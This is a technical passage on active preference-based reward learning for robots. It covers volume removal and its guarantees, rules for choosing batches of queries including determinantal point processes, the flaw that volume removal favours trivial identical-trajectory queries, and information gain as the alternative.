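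For any adaptive submodular quantity that more results can't be expected to reduce, Golovin and Krause compare a greedy policy that takes ℓ steps with the best possible policy that takes k. On average, the greedy policy achieves at least

1 − exp(−ℓ/k)

of what the best policy achieves. With equal numbers of questions, that is 63 per cent. Setting ℓ = k ln(1/ε) gives the guarantee that Bıyık and Sadigh quote from the 2017 paper: the greedy algorithm removes at least 1 − ε times as much volume as the best adaptive strategy after ln(1/ε) times as many questions. If the best strategy asks 20 questions, the greedy algorithm needs at most 46 to remove 90 per cent as much and 93 to remove 99 per cent as much.

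This guarantee is weaker than it may seem, because it concerns the volume removed rather than the volume left. Ten error-free answers that each halve the region leave 0.1 per cent of it. An algorithm that removes 90 per cent as much may leave 10 per cent, a hundred times more. Four even cuts would already satisfy the guarantee. It therefore provides little assurance about the later questions, when the algorithm is refining its estimate of the weights.

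The proof also assumes a perfect search. When Bıyık and Sadigh adapt it to their own algorithms, they say they ignore errors from using a finite sample of weights, approximating the logistic formula, searching a finite sample of trajectories, and non-convex optimisation. They also assume that people make mistakes exactly as the logistic model predicts. Non-convex optimisation is a particular problem for the 2017 method because the score can have many peaks as the controls vary, and a quasi-Newton search may stop at a low one.

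Golovin and Krause calculated how much an imperfect search weakens the guarantee. If every chosen question is at least 1/α as good as the best one available, the limit becomes 1 − exp(−ℓ/(αk)), so an algorithm that always finds questions at least half as good as the best one needs twice as many questions for the same guarantee. If each choice instead falls short by up to a fixed amount δ, the total loss is at most ℓδ. A roboticist would need to know α or δ to use these results, and a local search provides neither.

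### Other kinds of question

Volume removal works with any type of answer for which there is a probability model. Bıyık describes how to extend it to choosing the best of K trajectories. The logistic model becomes

P(ξᵢ | w) = exp(w·Φ(ξᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(w·Φ(ξⱼ)),

and the program looks for the K trajectories that minimise

Σᵢ (Σ_w P(ξᵢ | w))²,

where the inner sum runs over the sampled weights. The sum of squares is smallest when all K answers are equally likely, and the expected volume removed is then 1 − 1/K. This is 0.5 for two trajectories and 0.75 for four. The person has to watch more trajectories for each answer, and the search has more controls to optimise. *APReL* (2021), which describes a software library for this kind of reward learning, treats the best-of-K version as the next step after the pairwise method of 2017.

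A person who has watched several trajectories can also rank them all. In simulations of driving and of landing a spacecraft, Palan and colleagues found that the algorithm learned more from a full ranking than from a choice of the best trajectory, whether there were three options or five. Ranking three trajectories worked as well as picking the best of five.

Basu and colleagues added a question to each comparison, asking which feature was most responsible for the choice. They simulated drivers with 20 different sets of true weights for seven features, and the algorithm learned faster when it had both answers. In a small pilot study, they estimated how consistently real people answered. The rationality coefficient was 1.6 when people only compared trajectories and 5.65 when they also named a feature. With these coefficients, people would pick a trajectory that is better by one unit of reward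 83 per cent and 99.6 per cent of the time. Basu and colleagues suggest that the second kind of query was easier because the trajectories differed in only a few features.

Volume removal is still used, including for hypotheses that aren't weight vectors. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) applies it to reward machines, small automata that make the reward depend on what has happened so far. The algorithm starts with a list of machines that fit the data and requests the longer trajectories that are expected to eliminate the most candidates.

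### Tests in simulation and with people

Sadigh and colleagues tested the 2017 method in simulated driving against methods that did not choose queries actively and methods that did not synthesise them. Their method converged faster than both, which suggests that choosing the questions and composing new trajectories each helped. They also ran a user study. According to Bıyık and Sadigh, different users' learned preferences were very similar, both in that study and in their own later one with 10 people, because the driving task mostly captures natural driving behaviour. This similarity makes the task a poor test of whether the method can tell people with different preferences apart.

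Later papers used the method as a baseline, and their results give a better idea of how many questions it needs. Palan and colleagues compared it with a version that started from one demonstration, which provided a rough prior over the weights. They ran each condition eight times and measured the alignment. After one demonstration and 10 questions, their version matched the alignment that the standard method achieved after 30 questions in the driving task, 35 in the spacecraft task and 20 in a task where a robot arm reached for a target. Palan and colleagues argue that comparisons are slow at finding the right general region of weights but effective within it.

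Fifteen people then trained a real robot arm in two ways: with one demonstration and 15 volume-removal questions, and with five demonstrations and no questions. They significantly preferred the robot trained with questions. Many had struggled to steer the arm by keyboard, so the result partly reflects their poor demonstrations. The study did not compare volume removal with another way of choosing questions, so it can't show how much volume removal itself contributed.

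Bıyık and Sadigh's simulations show how much the search for trajectories matters. They first used an artificial system in which the controls were the features, so the algorithm could set ψ directly. Averaged over 10 runs with noisy answers, the 2017 method needed fewer questions than any alternative, including random questions and several methods that prepared ten questions at a time. But it did poorly in the spacecraft task and in one where a robot tossed a ball towards baskets, even though the simulated users never made a mistake. Bıyık and Sadigh suspect that the quasi-Newton search got stuck at poor local solutions. Their other methods avoided this by picking from 500,000 trajectory pairs generated in advance, which also spared the user a wait of more than a minute for each new question.

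## Asking several comparisons at once, 2018 to 2024

In 2018, Bıyık and Sadigh timed the 2017 method on five simulated tasks and found that it took between 79 and 189 seconds to compose each question. In the slowest task, a user would have waited an hour for 20 questions. Bıyık and Sadigh proposed choosing a batch of b questions from the same posterior and collecting all b answers before updating the weights. With batches of ten, the time per question fell to between 4 and 6 seconds.

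| Task | One question at a time (seconds) | Batches of ten (seconds per question) |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | 79.2 | 5.3–5.7 |
| Lunar Lander | 177.4 | 4.1–4.2 |
| Mountain Car | 96.4 | 3.8–4.0 |
| Swimmer | 188.9 | 3.8–4.1 |
| Tosser | 149.3 | 3.8–4.3 |

In explaining their work, Bıyık and Sadigh put the speed-up at 15 to 50 times. Only part of it comes from batching, because the batch methods also pick from the ready-made pool of 500,000 query pairs instead of searching the controls afresh. In the driving task, a batch of ten takes about 55 seconds, mostly for sampling weights and scoring the pool. Picking a single question from the pool would take nearly as long, so the pool alone would have cut the wait only from 79 seconds to about 55. By the same reasoning, it would have cut the wait in Swimmer from 189 seconds to about 40. Batching then spreads that time over ten questions.

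### Why the best questions make a poor batch

Filling a batch with the questions that have the highest individual scores is the obvious method, but it can choose a poor batch, as a small example shows. Suppose the passenger who cares about speed and clearance never makes mistakes and has answered one question, picking A for ψ = (1, 1). The possible weights are then the half circle from −45° to 135°. The pool has seven questions, and the car will ask three of them together. The car scores each question by volume removal, which for error-free answers is the smaller of the two shares into which the question cuts the half circle.

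| Question | ψ (speed, clearance) | Angle of the cut | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2.0, −2.0) | 45° | 0.50 |
| 2 | (2.2, −2.0) | 48° | 0.48 |
| 3 | (2.5, −2.0) | 51° | 0.46 |
| 4 | (2.0, −0.9) | 66° | 0.38 |
| 5 | (2.0, −0.6) | 73° | 0.34 |
| 6 | (2.5, 0) | 90° | 0.25 |
| 7 | (0, −2.5) | 0° | 0.25 |

Questions 1, 2 and 3 score best, but their cuts lie within about six degrees of one another. The answer to question 1 therefore predicts the other two unless the true weights lie between the cuts, which happens 4 per cent of the time. The three answers together provide 1.2 bits on average, compared with 1 bit from question 1 alone. If the passenger sometimes makes mistakes, a near-repeat helps check the first answer, but it is usually less useful than a substantially different question.

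A real pool has many such near-copies, because small changes in the controls barely affect ψ or the score. Ideally the algorithm would score each whole batch by how much its answers reveal together, but there are about 2 × 10¹⁶ ways to choose ten questions from just 200, too many to check.

### Four rules for filling a batch

Bıyık and Sadigh compared four shortcuts. The first, greedy selection, takes the b highest-scoring questions, which are questions 1, 2 and 3 in the example. The other three start with a shortlist of the 20b highest-scoring questions, to keep low-scoring ones out of the batch, and then use the distances between the ψ vectors to choose a batch that is spread out. In the example, all seven questions are on the shortlist.

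Medoid selection groups the shortlist into b clusters and takes the medoid of each, the member with the smallest average distance to the rest of its cluster. The clusters here are {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {7}, and the medoids are 2, 5 and 7. A cluster's mean would be easier to compute, but it may not correspond to any pair of trajectories.

Boundary medoid selection spreads the batch out more. It first finds the convex hull of the shortlist, which in two dimensions is the outline of a rubber band stretched around the points, and discards the points inside it. Only questions 3, 6 and 7 lie on the outline, so each becomes its own cluster and all three enter the batch. But *APReL* notes that software can't always find the hull efficiently.

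Successive elimination repeatedly finds the two closest vectors and removes the one with the lower score:

1. Questions 1 and 2 are 0.2 apart, so the algorithm removes 2.
2. Questions 4 and 5 are 0.3 apart, so it removes 5.
3. Questions 1 and 3 are 0.5 apart, so it removes 3.
4. Questions 4 and 6 are 1.03 apart, so it removes 6.

Questions 1, 4 and 7 remain.

| Rule | Batch | Cuts | Average information (bits) |
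|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1, 2, 3 | 45°, 48°, 51° | 1.22 |
| Medoids | 2, 5, 7 | 48°, 73°, 0° | 1.94 |
| Boundary medoids | 3, 6, 7 | 51°, 90°, 0° | 1.99 |
| Successive elimination | 1, 4, 7 | 45°, 66°, 0° | 1.89 |

Three cuts divide an arc into at most four pieces, so no batch of three can provide more than 2 bits here. Every rule except greedy selection comes close to that limit, and the small differences between those rules depend on where the seven candidates lie.

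The distance between two ψ vectors is only a rough guide to how different their cuts are. If the car shows the trajectories of question 1 in the opposite order, ψ becomes (−2, 2). This vector and the original are 5.7 units apart, farther apart than any two questions in the table are, yet they produce the same cut. A rule based on plain Euclidean distance would treat the two versions as very different questions.

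### What the guarantee covers

Bıyık and Sadigh adapted the 2017 guarantee to greedy selection and successive elimination. Their version differs only in multiplying the number of questions by the batch size, b. For batches of ten, the bound for removing 90 per cent as much volume as the best 20-question strategy rises from 46 questions to about 460.

The proof uses the fact that both rules keep the top-scoring question in the shortlist. Successive elimination does so because it never removes a question in favour of a lower-scoring one. Each batch therefore does at least as well as the single question that the one-at-a-time algorithm would have asked. The bound is so pessimistic because the proof does not count any benefit from the other b − 1 questions, and the bound would hold even if they were copies of the first.

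Medoid selection and boundary medoid selection have no such guarantee because they can drop the best question, as both do in the example. Greedy selection has the guarantee but did worst in the simulations, behind both of these rules, so the guarantee doesn't help in choosing a rule.

### Simulations and a study with ten people

In Bıyık and Sadigh's artificial system, where the controls are the features, successive elimination did best of the four rules, followed by boundary medoids, medoids and greedy selection. The first three all beat greedy selection significantly, and successive elimination also beat medoids significantly (p < 0.05 for each). The remaining comparisons reached only p < 0.13. These p-values are probably too low, because the test pooled measurements from nine points in each run, which are not independent.

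In the more realistic tasks, the rules performed similarly except in Mountain Car and Tosser, where successive elimination did best. Random questions did poorly throughout. The batch methods beat one-at-a-time optimisation in Lunar Lander and Tosser, but this does not show that batches are more informative per question than a well-chosen sequence, because the batch methods used a better search.

Ten people then answered 150 questions about each of two tasks, driving and tossing a ball towards baskets, in batches chosen by successive elimination. The later journal version, *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Bıyık, Anari and Sadigh, 2024), adds that participants were told to aim for safe and efficient driving but could choose either basket as the target.

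In the driving task, eight people ended up with similar weights. Of the other two, one preferred a collision to leaving the road, and the other saw some collisions as near misses and would accept them to keep up speed. After 150 answers, the learned weights for these two were still noticeably more spread out than the others'. In the tossing task, the learned weights fell into four groups. Three people preferred the nearer basket, and most of the rest preferred the farther one, though some of them disagreed about whether the nearer basket was better than a long throw that missed. For another group, the posterior stayed wide because they did not know how to compare throws that landed between the baskets.

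The posterior may have stayed wide after so many answers because people answered inconsistently, or because they cared about something that a weighted sum of four features can't express. The study could not separate these explanations. It also tested only successive elimination, so it shows that batches can work with people but not that this rule works better than another. Bıyık and Sadigh judged that about 70 answers were enough for sensible driving and 100 for tossing. They judged the driving in a scenario where the speed was fixed and the algorithm controlled only the steering, which is an easier test than driving in general.

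### Determinantal point processes

Successive elimination weighs score against distance one pair at a time. In *Batch Active Learning Using Determinantal Point Processes*, Bıyık, Anari and colleagues (2019) replaced it with a formula that rates a whole batch. A determinantal point process (DPP) is a "repulsive" probability distribution over subsets, meaning that a subset is less likely if its members are similar.

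The algorithm builds a table L with one row and one column for each question. If q is a question's score and ‖ψᵢ − ψⱼ‖ is the distance between two questions, their similarity and their entry in the table are

sᵢⱼ = exp(−‖ψᵢ − ψⱼ‖² / 2σ²) and Lᵢⱼ = qᵢ sᵢⱼ qⱼ,

where σ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. The probability of a batch is proportional to the determinant of the part of L that belongs to it. For two questions, this is

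L₁₁L₂₂ − L₁₂L₂₁ = q₁² q₂² (1 − s²).

High scores increase the first two factors, and similarity reduces the last one. If the questions are identical, s = 1 and the determinant is 0, however high their scores. The determinant is the squared area of a parallelogram with sides of length q₁ and q₂ that meet at an angle with cosine s.

In the seven-question example, suppose question 1 is already in the batch and σ = 1. The determinant then ranks the possible partners as follows.

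| Partner for question 1 | Distance | Similarity | Partner's score | Determinant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.002 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.012 |
| 4 | 1.10 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.026 |
| 5 | 1.40 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.025 |
| 6 or 7 | 2.06 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.015 |

Question 2 has the highest score of the possible partners for question 1 but gives the lowest determinant, because it nearly repeats question 1. Questions 6 and 7 are farthest from question 1 but have low scores, so question 4 offers the best balance of score and distance.

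An exponent γ on the scores sets how much they count relative to distance. With γ = 0, only distance matters, and questions 6 and 7 tie for first. With γ = 4, the scores matter so much that question 3 becomes the best partner.

Finding the most probable batch is NP-hard, so the algorithm builds a batch one question at a time. It starts with the top-scoring question, then repeatedly adds the question that gives the largest determinant. In the example, with γ = 1, it picks questions 1, 4 and 7, in that order, which is the same batch that successive elimination picks. Because the first pick is always the top-scoring question, the guarantee with the factor b applies here too.

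Bıyık and colleagues also devised a method with a better worst-case bound. In tests on random points, it found a batch at least as good as the step-by-step method's in 93 per cent of trials with three items and 97 per cent with twenty. They still used the step-by-step method in their main experiments because it was considerably faster.

They compared the DPP with the four earlier rules on four tasks, using 100 simulated reward functions per task and a new pool of 100,000 questions. After 30 answers, the DPP had significantly better alignment than every other rule in every task (p < 0.05), except in the artificial system, where successive elimination matched it.

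Unlike successive elimination, the DPP requires choosing settings, which is a common objection to methods that add diversity to a batch. *Batch Bayesian Active Learning with Partial Batch Label Sampling* (2025) argues that such methods need tuning for each dataset, which is impractical when researchers collect the data only once. Bıyık and colleagues avoided this problem by tuning γ on another 100 simulated reward functions, which required no human answers. They chose γ = 4 for a robot arm, 1 for tossing and the artificial system, and 0 for driving, but the choice made little difference. At γ = 0, the algorithm ignores scores after the shortlist, so for driving it was apparently enough to exclude weak questions and then pick a diverse batch from the rest.

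### The 2024 tests

For the journal version, Bıyık and colleagues replaced the volume-removal score with information gain because volume removal fails in some cases. They fixed γ at 1 and simulated 100 users, each with different weights, on each of five tasks. The users made no mistakes and answered 60 questions, or 90 in Lunar Lander, which has six features.

They added a method that tries to maximise the joint information of the whole batch directly. It uses simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts a worse batch to avoid getting stuck, and it was given only as much time as the slowest of the other methods. The overall ranking, from best to worst, was DPP, successive elimination, simulated annealing, boundary medoids, medoids and greedy selection. The DPP beat every other method in four tasks (p < 0.005), while successive elimination was best in Lunar Lander. Simulated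 annealing came third despite having the right objective, which shows that a good approximation can beat a time-limited search for the optimum. It might have done better with more time, but a longer search would use up some of the time that batching is meant to save.

The DPP achieved its advantage with almost no extra computation. In the driving task, it took 2.89 seconds per question, compared with 2.85 for greedy selection, 3.23 for successive elimination and 36.4 for one-at-a-time optimisation. One-at-a-time optimisation took 146 seconds in Swimmer and could not produce questions in a reasonable time for the robot arm, where each trajectory has seven controls over 19 time steps and a pair therefore has 266 adjustable numbers.

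One-at-a-time optimisation again did poorly in Lunar Lander and Tosser, even with the new score. Bıyık and colleagues say this method would learn more per question than the DPP if it also picked from the pool, but that rescoring the pool after every answer would be too slow. They tested the DPP only with simulated users. The human study in the journal version used successive elimination and volume removal.

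### Adaptivity, waiting and parallel answers

The later questions in a batch can't be based on the earlier answers, so a batch can provide less information than the same number of questions asked in turn. In the half-circle example, three error-free answers provide at most 2 bits in a batch but could provide 3 in turn. The loss is smaller when there are more features. Ten cuts through the origin divide a two-dimensional weight space into at most 20 regions, which limits the batch to 4.3 bits. In four dimensions, they can create 260 regions, which raises the limit to 8 bits, while ten questions asked in turn could provide up to 10.

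Whether batching saves time overall depends on how long people take to answer. Suppose a passenger needs 15 seconds to watch two trajectories and choose. At the 2024 speeds for driving, each question takes 51 seconds in total when the algorithm composes questions one at a time and 18 seconds in a batch, so the batch finishes first unless it needs almost three times as many questions. If the passenger needs a minute per question, the batch loses its advantage once it needs about 1.5 times as many. Faster computers also reduce the advantage of batches, because they shorten the wait but not the time people spend answering.

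Batches also let several people answer at once, a benefit that does not depend on computing speed. Ten people with similar preferences could each answer one question from a batch of ten, whereas asking one question at a time would leave nine of them idle. This helps in learning how a group wants a robot to behave, but not in learning a single user's preferences.

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) trains reward models on people's choices between chatbot responses, using batches of 50 because waiting for each label is often impractical. In robotics and control, *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences* (2026) adds several trajectory pairs per round to teach a controller its objective. It selects pairs by combining the model's uncertainty about each pair with the pair's distance from those already labelled, which avoids repeating questions within a round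 or from earlier rounds.

Bıyık and Sadigh suggest starting with small batches and enlarging them, since the first answers are the most informative. The chatbot experiments suggest the opposite, because a design that ignored the answers did well at first and then stalled, while a method that adapted to them started slowly and caught up. Geometry partly explains this. Before the first answer, when all directions are equally likely, a batch with one question per feature and all its cuts at right angles gives one bit per error-free answer, which is the most any sequence could give. If the robot can produce those cuts, it loses no information by asking the first few questions together.

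## Why volume removal can pick identical or indistinguishable trajectories

Pools and batches made volume removal faster but did not change the score it uses to choose questions. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved in *Asking Easy Questions* that no question can score higher than one in which the car shows its passenger the same trajectory twice and asks which is better. The answer to this question, which they call the trivial query, carries no information about the weights.

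### The proof

Suppose a question offers K trajectories, and let p̄ᵢ be the probability of answer i, averaged over the posterior. Answer i removes a volume of 1 − p̄ᵢ and has a probability of p̄ᵢ, so the expected volume removed is

Σ p̄ᵢ(1 − p̄ᵢ) = 1 − Σ p̄ᵢ².

The K probabilities sum to 1, so

Σ (p̄ᵢ − 1/K)² = Σ p̄ᵢ² − 1/K.

The left side is a sum of squares, so it can't be negative. Therefore Σ p̄ᵢ² is at least 1/K, and no query can remove more than 1 − 1/K. When all the trajectories are identical, the logistic choice model gives each one a probability of 1/K, whatever the weights, so this trivial query reaches the limit. The 2017 score has the same flaw, because the trivial query also reaches that score's maximum of 0.5.

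Any other question also reaches the limit if its answers are equally likely on average. The table compares the trivial query with two questions that the passenger can answer without error.

| Question | P(A) under the possible weights | Average P(A) | Expected volume removed | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical trajectories | 0.5 for all | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0 |
| Clear even split | 1 for half, 0 for half | 0.50 | 0.500 | 1 |
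| Clear 3:1 split | 1 for three quarters, 0 for a quarter | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.81 |

Volume removal gives the worthless first question the same score as the ideal second one and a higher score than the third, which would provide 0.81 bits.

The proof printed by Bıyık and colleagues instead squares each P(i | w) before averaging over the weights, which gives 1 − E[Σ P(i | w)²]. The trivial query is still optimal under this formula, so the theorem stands. But both of the clear questions would score 0. This conflicts with the paper's formula for sampled weights and with its example, where a clear even split ties with a coin flip. The two formulas differ by the variance of P(i | w) across the weights, summed over the answers. That variance measures how much the predicted answer from the passenger depends on the weights, and this dependence is the reason for asking the question.

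Bıyık and Sadigh's 2018 paper on batches has a similar ambiguity. They describe volume removal as maximising the conditional entropy of the answer given w, which literally means the uncertainty that would remain if the weights were known. That uncertainty is one bit for identical trajectories and zero for a question that splits the weights evenly and has a clear answer under each. But they also explain that they want questions whose outcome is very uncertain given the current knowledge of w, which fits the formula that averages over w first.

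### Removing mass without learning anything

Volume removal can make this mistake because it measures the posterior before rescaling it. Take four equally probable weight vectors, each with a mass of 0.25. An answer about identical trajectories multiplies every mass by 0.5, which removes half the total, but rescaling restores each mass to 0.25. If a query instead divides the candidates evenly and its answer clearly rules out half of them, the masses become 0.25, 0.25, 0 and 0. This also removes half the total, but rescaling gives 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, so two candidates have been eliminated.

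If the car asked about identical pairs ten times in a row, it would remove 99.9 per cent of the volume but leave the posterior unchanged. Greedy volume removal can therefore meet its guarantee of staying close to the best strategy without learning anything. Bıyık and colleagues concede in the 2020 journal version that the guarantee reveals little about learning because it concerns the unnormalised distribution.

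### The formula behind the score

The proof requires only that the choice model's answer probabilities sum to 1 and that identical options are equally likely. Some programs replace the logistic formula with the approximation min(1, exp(I w·ψ)). Identical trajectories score 0 under this approximation because its probabilities do not sum to 1.

Under the approximation, a query also removes more volume when the candidates' preferences are clear than when they are close. Suppose there are two equally probable candidates, one with w·ψ = x and the other with w·ψ = −x, where x > 0. Either answer then removes (1 − exp(−x))/2, which increases with x.

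| w·ψ | Score with the logistic formula | Score with the approximation | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| ±0.2 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.007 |
| ±0.7 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| ±3 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.72 |

The approximation puts these four questions in the right order, but it still gives too much weight to balance. If three quarters of the probability lies at w·ψ = 3 and a quarter at −3, the question provides 0.57 bits but scores only 0.24. The balanced question at ±0.7 scores slightly higher, though it provides about a seventh as much information. Scoring with the approximation removes the trivial optimum but leaves some of the bias towards nearly equal options.

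Whether a program had the flaw therefore depends on which formula it used to score questions, and the published descriptions don't always make this clear. *Asking Easy Questions* defines its choice model as the logistic one, so the theorem applies to the objective stated there. In the 2018 paper, Bıyık and Sadigh introduce the approximation to speed up the sampling of weights, then write the score with the same symbol, p(I | w), which could mean either formula. Their blog post puts the score next to the logistic formula and does not mention the approximation. The abstract of the 2017 paper by Sadigh and colleagues mentions only a log-concave distribution, which fits both formulas. The theorem applies to volume removal with a proper choice model, so it may not cover every program called volume removal.

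### Questions that are hard but not trivial

A trivial query is useless no matter who answers it. A hard query shows two different trajectories that seem about equally good to the person choosing. Bıyık and colleagues give an example similar to the two merging speeds, in which a household robot is learning how fast to reach for plates. Every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely to be right, so the robot halves the range by asking whether 4.9 or 5.1 is better.

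The robot could have divided the range at the same point by asking about 3 and 7. To compare the two questions, suppose the reward of a speed falls by a tenth of its squared distance from the speed the person likes best. (This reward is linear if the features are speed and squared speed.)

| | 4.9 or 5.1 m/s | 3 or 7 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred speed at which the choice tips | 5 m/s | 5 m/s |
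| Chance that someone who prefers 2 m/s picks the slower option | 53% | 92% |
| Expected volume removed | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Information gain (bits) | 0.002 | 0.45 |

Volume removal is indifferent between a question worth almost half a bit and one worth about two thousandths of a bit.

When a question is unbalanced, volume removal can favour similar trajectories. With four candidate passengers at 0°, 15°, 30° and 45° on the circle, the question with ψ = (1, 0) scored 0.29, because all four would probably pick the faster trajectory. If the car makes the two trajectories ten times more alike, so that ψ = (0.1, 0), every passenger's answer becomes more random and the score rises to 0.48. The question was already nearly useless and is now even less useful, but its score is almost at the maximum and well above the 0.25 that the clear 3:1 split gets when scored by the smaller of its two removed volumes.

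Two trajectories can look different and still be hard to choose between. A passenger whose weights lie at 22.5° is almost indifferent when ψ = (1, −2.4), even though one trajectory is one unit faster and the other has much more clearance. The question is easier for passengers at 0° or 45°, so the answer still provides some information. But two visibly different trajectories can also have the same features, such as passing another car on the left or on the right at the same speed and distance. Then ψ = 0, and the question is as uninformative as a trivial one. The passenger may still have a definite preference, but no weights on speed and clearance can explain it.

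### Why the method still worked

The 2017 method learned people's preferences even though the trivial query, which is worthless, was among its best-scoring queries. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this success to the non-convexity of the optimization problem. A local search stops at a peak near its starting point, and that peak is usually not the trivial query.

This explanation is more plausible because every balanced question scores as high as the trivial one. The search can therefore avoid the trivial question without ending at a lower peak, and it can stop at the first balanced question it reaches. If it starts from two random sets of controls, the trajectories will probably be quite different, and they may still be different when it stops. How useful the question is then depends on the starting point, since nothing in the score keeps the trajectories apart. Before the first answer, when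 the posterior is symmetric about the origin, every possible question scores exactly 0.5.

In practice, the program estimates the score from a sample of weights, which breaks ties in favour of similar trajectories. For a clear even split, a random sample rarely contains equal numbers of weights on both sides of the cut. With M independent samples, the estimated volume falls short of 0.5 by 1/(2M) on average, or 0.0005 for 1,000 samples. The trivial query has no such shortfall, because every sampled weight vector gives a probability of exactly 0.5. This small difference is enough to put identical trajectories first in an exhaustive search.

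Picking from a finite pool offers some protection, since two random sets of controls almost never produce identical trajectories, but the pool can still contain close matches. The 2019 tests used 500,000 pairs generated from random controls, and people still reported that they could not distinguish the options in several volume-removal questions.

The risk also depends on how researchers build the pool. For a lunar-landing task, *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (2021) trained ten controllers on different reward functions and recorded 100 landings from each. About a tenth of all possible pairs come from the same controller, so the two landings in such a pair may be much alike. The paper notes that volume removal performs suboptimally where similar trajectories exist.

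Another approach is to make the difference between the trajectories part of the search. *APReL* describes a method by Katz, Le Bihan and Kochenderfer that looks for two probable weight vectors that differ strongly, then shows the best trajectory for each.

### Letting people answer "About Equal"

People who can't see a difference between two trajectories have to guess if they must pick one. Bıyık and colleagues added a third answer, "About Equal", using a model of indifference that Krishnan published in 1977. The model has a parameter δ, the minimum perceivable difference, and gives the three answers these probabilities:

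P(A | w) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ − w·ψ))

P(B | w) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + w·ψ))

P(About Equal | w) = (exp(2δ) − 1) × P(A | w) × P(B | w).

When δ = 0, the probability of "About Equal" is zero and the other two probabilities follow the ordinary logistic model. When δ = 1, the value used in the tests, a person shown two identical trajectories says "About Equal" 46 per cent of the time and picks each trajectory 27 per cent of the time. The chance of "About Equal" falls to 10 per cent when w·ψ = ±3. An "About Equal" answer therefore favours weights in a band around the cut, while picking a trajectory favours the weights on one side.

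With three possible answers, a question can remove at most 2/3 of the volume, and only if all three answers are equally likely on average. The trivial query no longer reaches this limit when δ = 1, and Bıyık and colleagues credit this change with improving volume removal in their simulations. But the trivial query still scores well, as the table shows for two equally probable candidates on opposite sides of the cut.

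| w·ψ for the two candidates | Average probability of A / B / About Equal | Expected volume removed | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (identical trajectories) | 0.27 / 0.27 / 0.46 | 0.64 | 0 |
| ±1.31 | 0.33 / 0.33 / 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Very large (clear even split) | 0.50 / 0.50 / 0 | 0.50 | 1 |

The best-scoring question is now one the person would call "About Equal" a third of the time. It provides some information, but much less than the clear split, which scores lowest of the three.

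The remedy also depends on δ. If δ is at most ln 2 (about 0.69), people answer "About Equal" to identical trajectories at most a third of the time. Making the trajectories different can only lower that share, so the trivial query remains a global optimum. The trivial query scores below a clear even split only when δ exceeds ln 5 (about 1.61), where people answer "About Equal" to identical trajectories more than two thirds of the time.

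Besides preventing trivial queries, the third answer, "About Equal", consistently reduced the number of wrong answers in the simulations. Bıyık and colleagues also tested whether "About Equal" answers were themselves informative by comparing a learner that used them with one that discarded them. Using them improved learning in the driving, tossing and robot-arm tasks but made little difference in the fourth task, a simulated linear dynamical system.

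A robot usually does not know a person's δ in advance. In a further simulation, each of 100 users had a δ drawn at random between 0 and 2. The algorithm chose its questions by information gain and had to learn δ together with the weights. It learned more slowly than when it knew δ, but faster than when users had to pick one of the two trajectories.

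## Information gain: questions the robot cannot predict but the person can answer

In their 2019 paper, Bıyık and colleagues proved that the trivial query is optimal for volume removal and proposed choosing the question with the largest information gain instead. Entropy pursuit uses the same criterion, but Bıyık and colleagues replaced its fixed error rate with the logistic choice model, so information gain also depends on how clear the choice is to the person.

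### Two kinds of uncertainty

Information gain, H(w) − E[H(w | answer)], is the average of log₂ P(w | answer) − log₂ P(w) over all weights and answers. By Bayes' rule,

P(w | answer) / P(w) = P(answer | w) / P(answer),

so the average stays the same if log₂ P(answer | w) − log₂ P(answer) takes the place of the original difference. This gives a formula about the answer instead of the weights:

information gain = H(answer) − E[H(answer | w)].

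H(answer) is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will say. E[H(answer | w)] is the person's own uncertainty, meaning the randomness that would remain in the answer if the robot knew the weights, averaged over the posterior. A two-option question provides a full bit of information only if the robot considers both answers equally likely and the person is sure which one to give.

Volume removal measures only the robot's uncertainty about the answer, while information gain subtracts the person's uncertainty from the robot's. For identical trajectories, both uncertainties equal one bit, so the gain is zero, the lowest possible score. Bıyık and colleagues did not have to add a separate reward for easy questions, because the robot learns little from a question that the person can't answer reliably.

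### A calculation with four weights

To estimate the gain from M sampled weight vectors, the program computes

(1/M) Σ_answers Σ_w P(answer | w) log₂ [ M × P(answer | w) / Σ_w′ P(answer | w′) ].

The fraction compares the probability of an answer under one weight vector with its average probability under all of them. If the two are equal for every sample, each logarithm is zero and so is the gain.

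The table applies the formula to the four equally probable passengers at 0°, 15°, 30° and 45° on the circle.

| ψ (speed, clearance) | P(A) at 0°, 15°, 30°, 45° | Robot's uncertainty (bits) | Person's uncertainty (bits) | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.73, 0.72, 0.70, 0.67 | 0.872 | 0.870 | 0.002 |
| (1, −2.4) | 0.73, 0.59, 0.42, 0.27 | 1.000 | 0.910 | 0.090 |
| (4, −9.6) | 0.98, 0.80, 0.21, 0.02 | 1.000 | 0.432 | 0.568 |

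For ψ = (1, −2.4), the four probabilities average 0.50, so the robot's uncertainty is one bit. The passengers at 0° and 45° each have an uncertainty of 0.84 bits, and the two in between each have 0.98. The average is 0.91 bits, so the information gain is 1 − 0.91 = 0.09 bits. The question with ψ = (4, −9.6) makes the same cut, and volume removal gives both questions the same score. But the second question's trajectories differ four times as much, so the passengers answer more reliably and the robot learns six times as much.

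Bıyık and colleagues point out that this score takes the same order of computation as volume removal. With M samples and K possible answers, both methods compute M × K probabilities and add them up for each answer. Volume removal then squares the K totals, while information gain takes M × K logarithms, so the work for both is proportional to M × K. This holds as long as the program computes each total once, since recomputing it for every sample would make the work grow with M². With 100 samples and a pool of 500,000 pairs, either method computes 100 million probabilities to choose one question.

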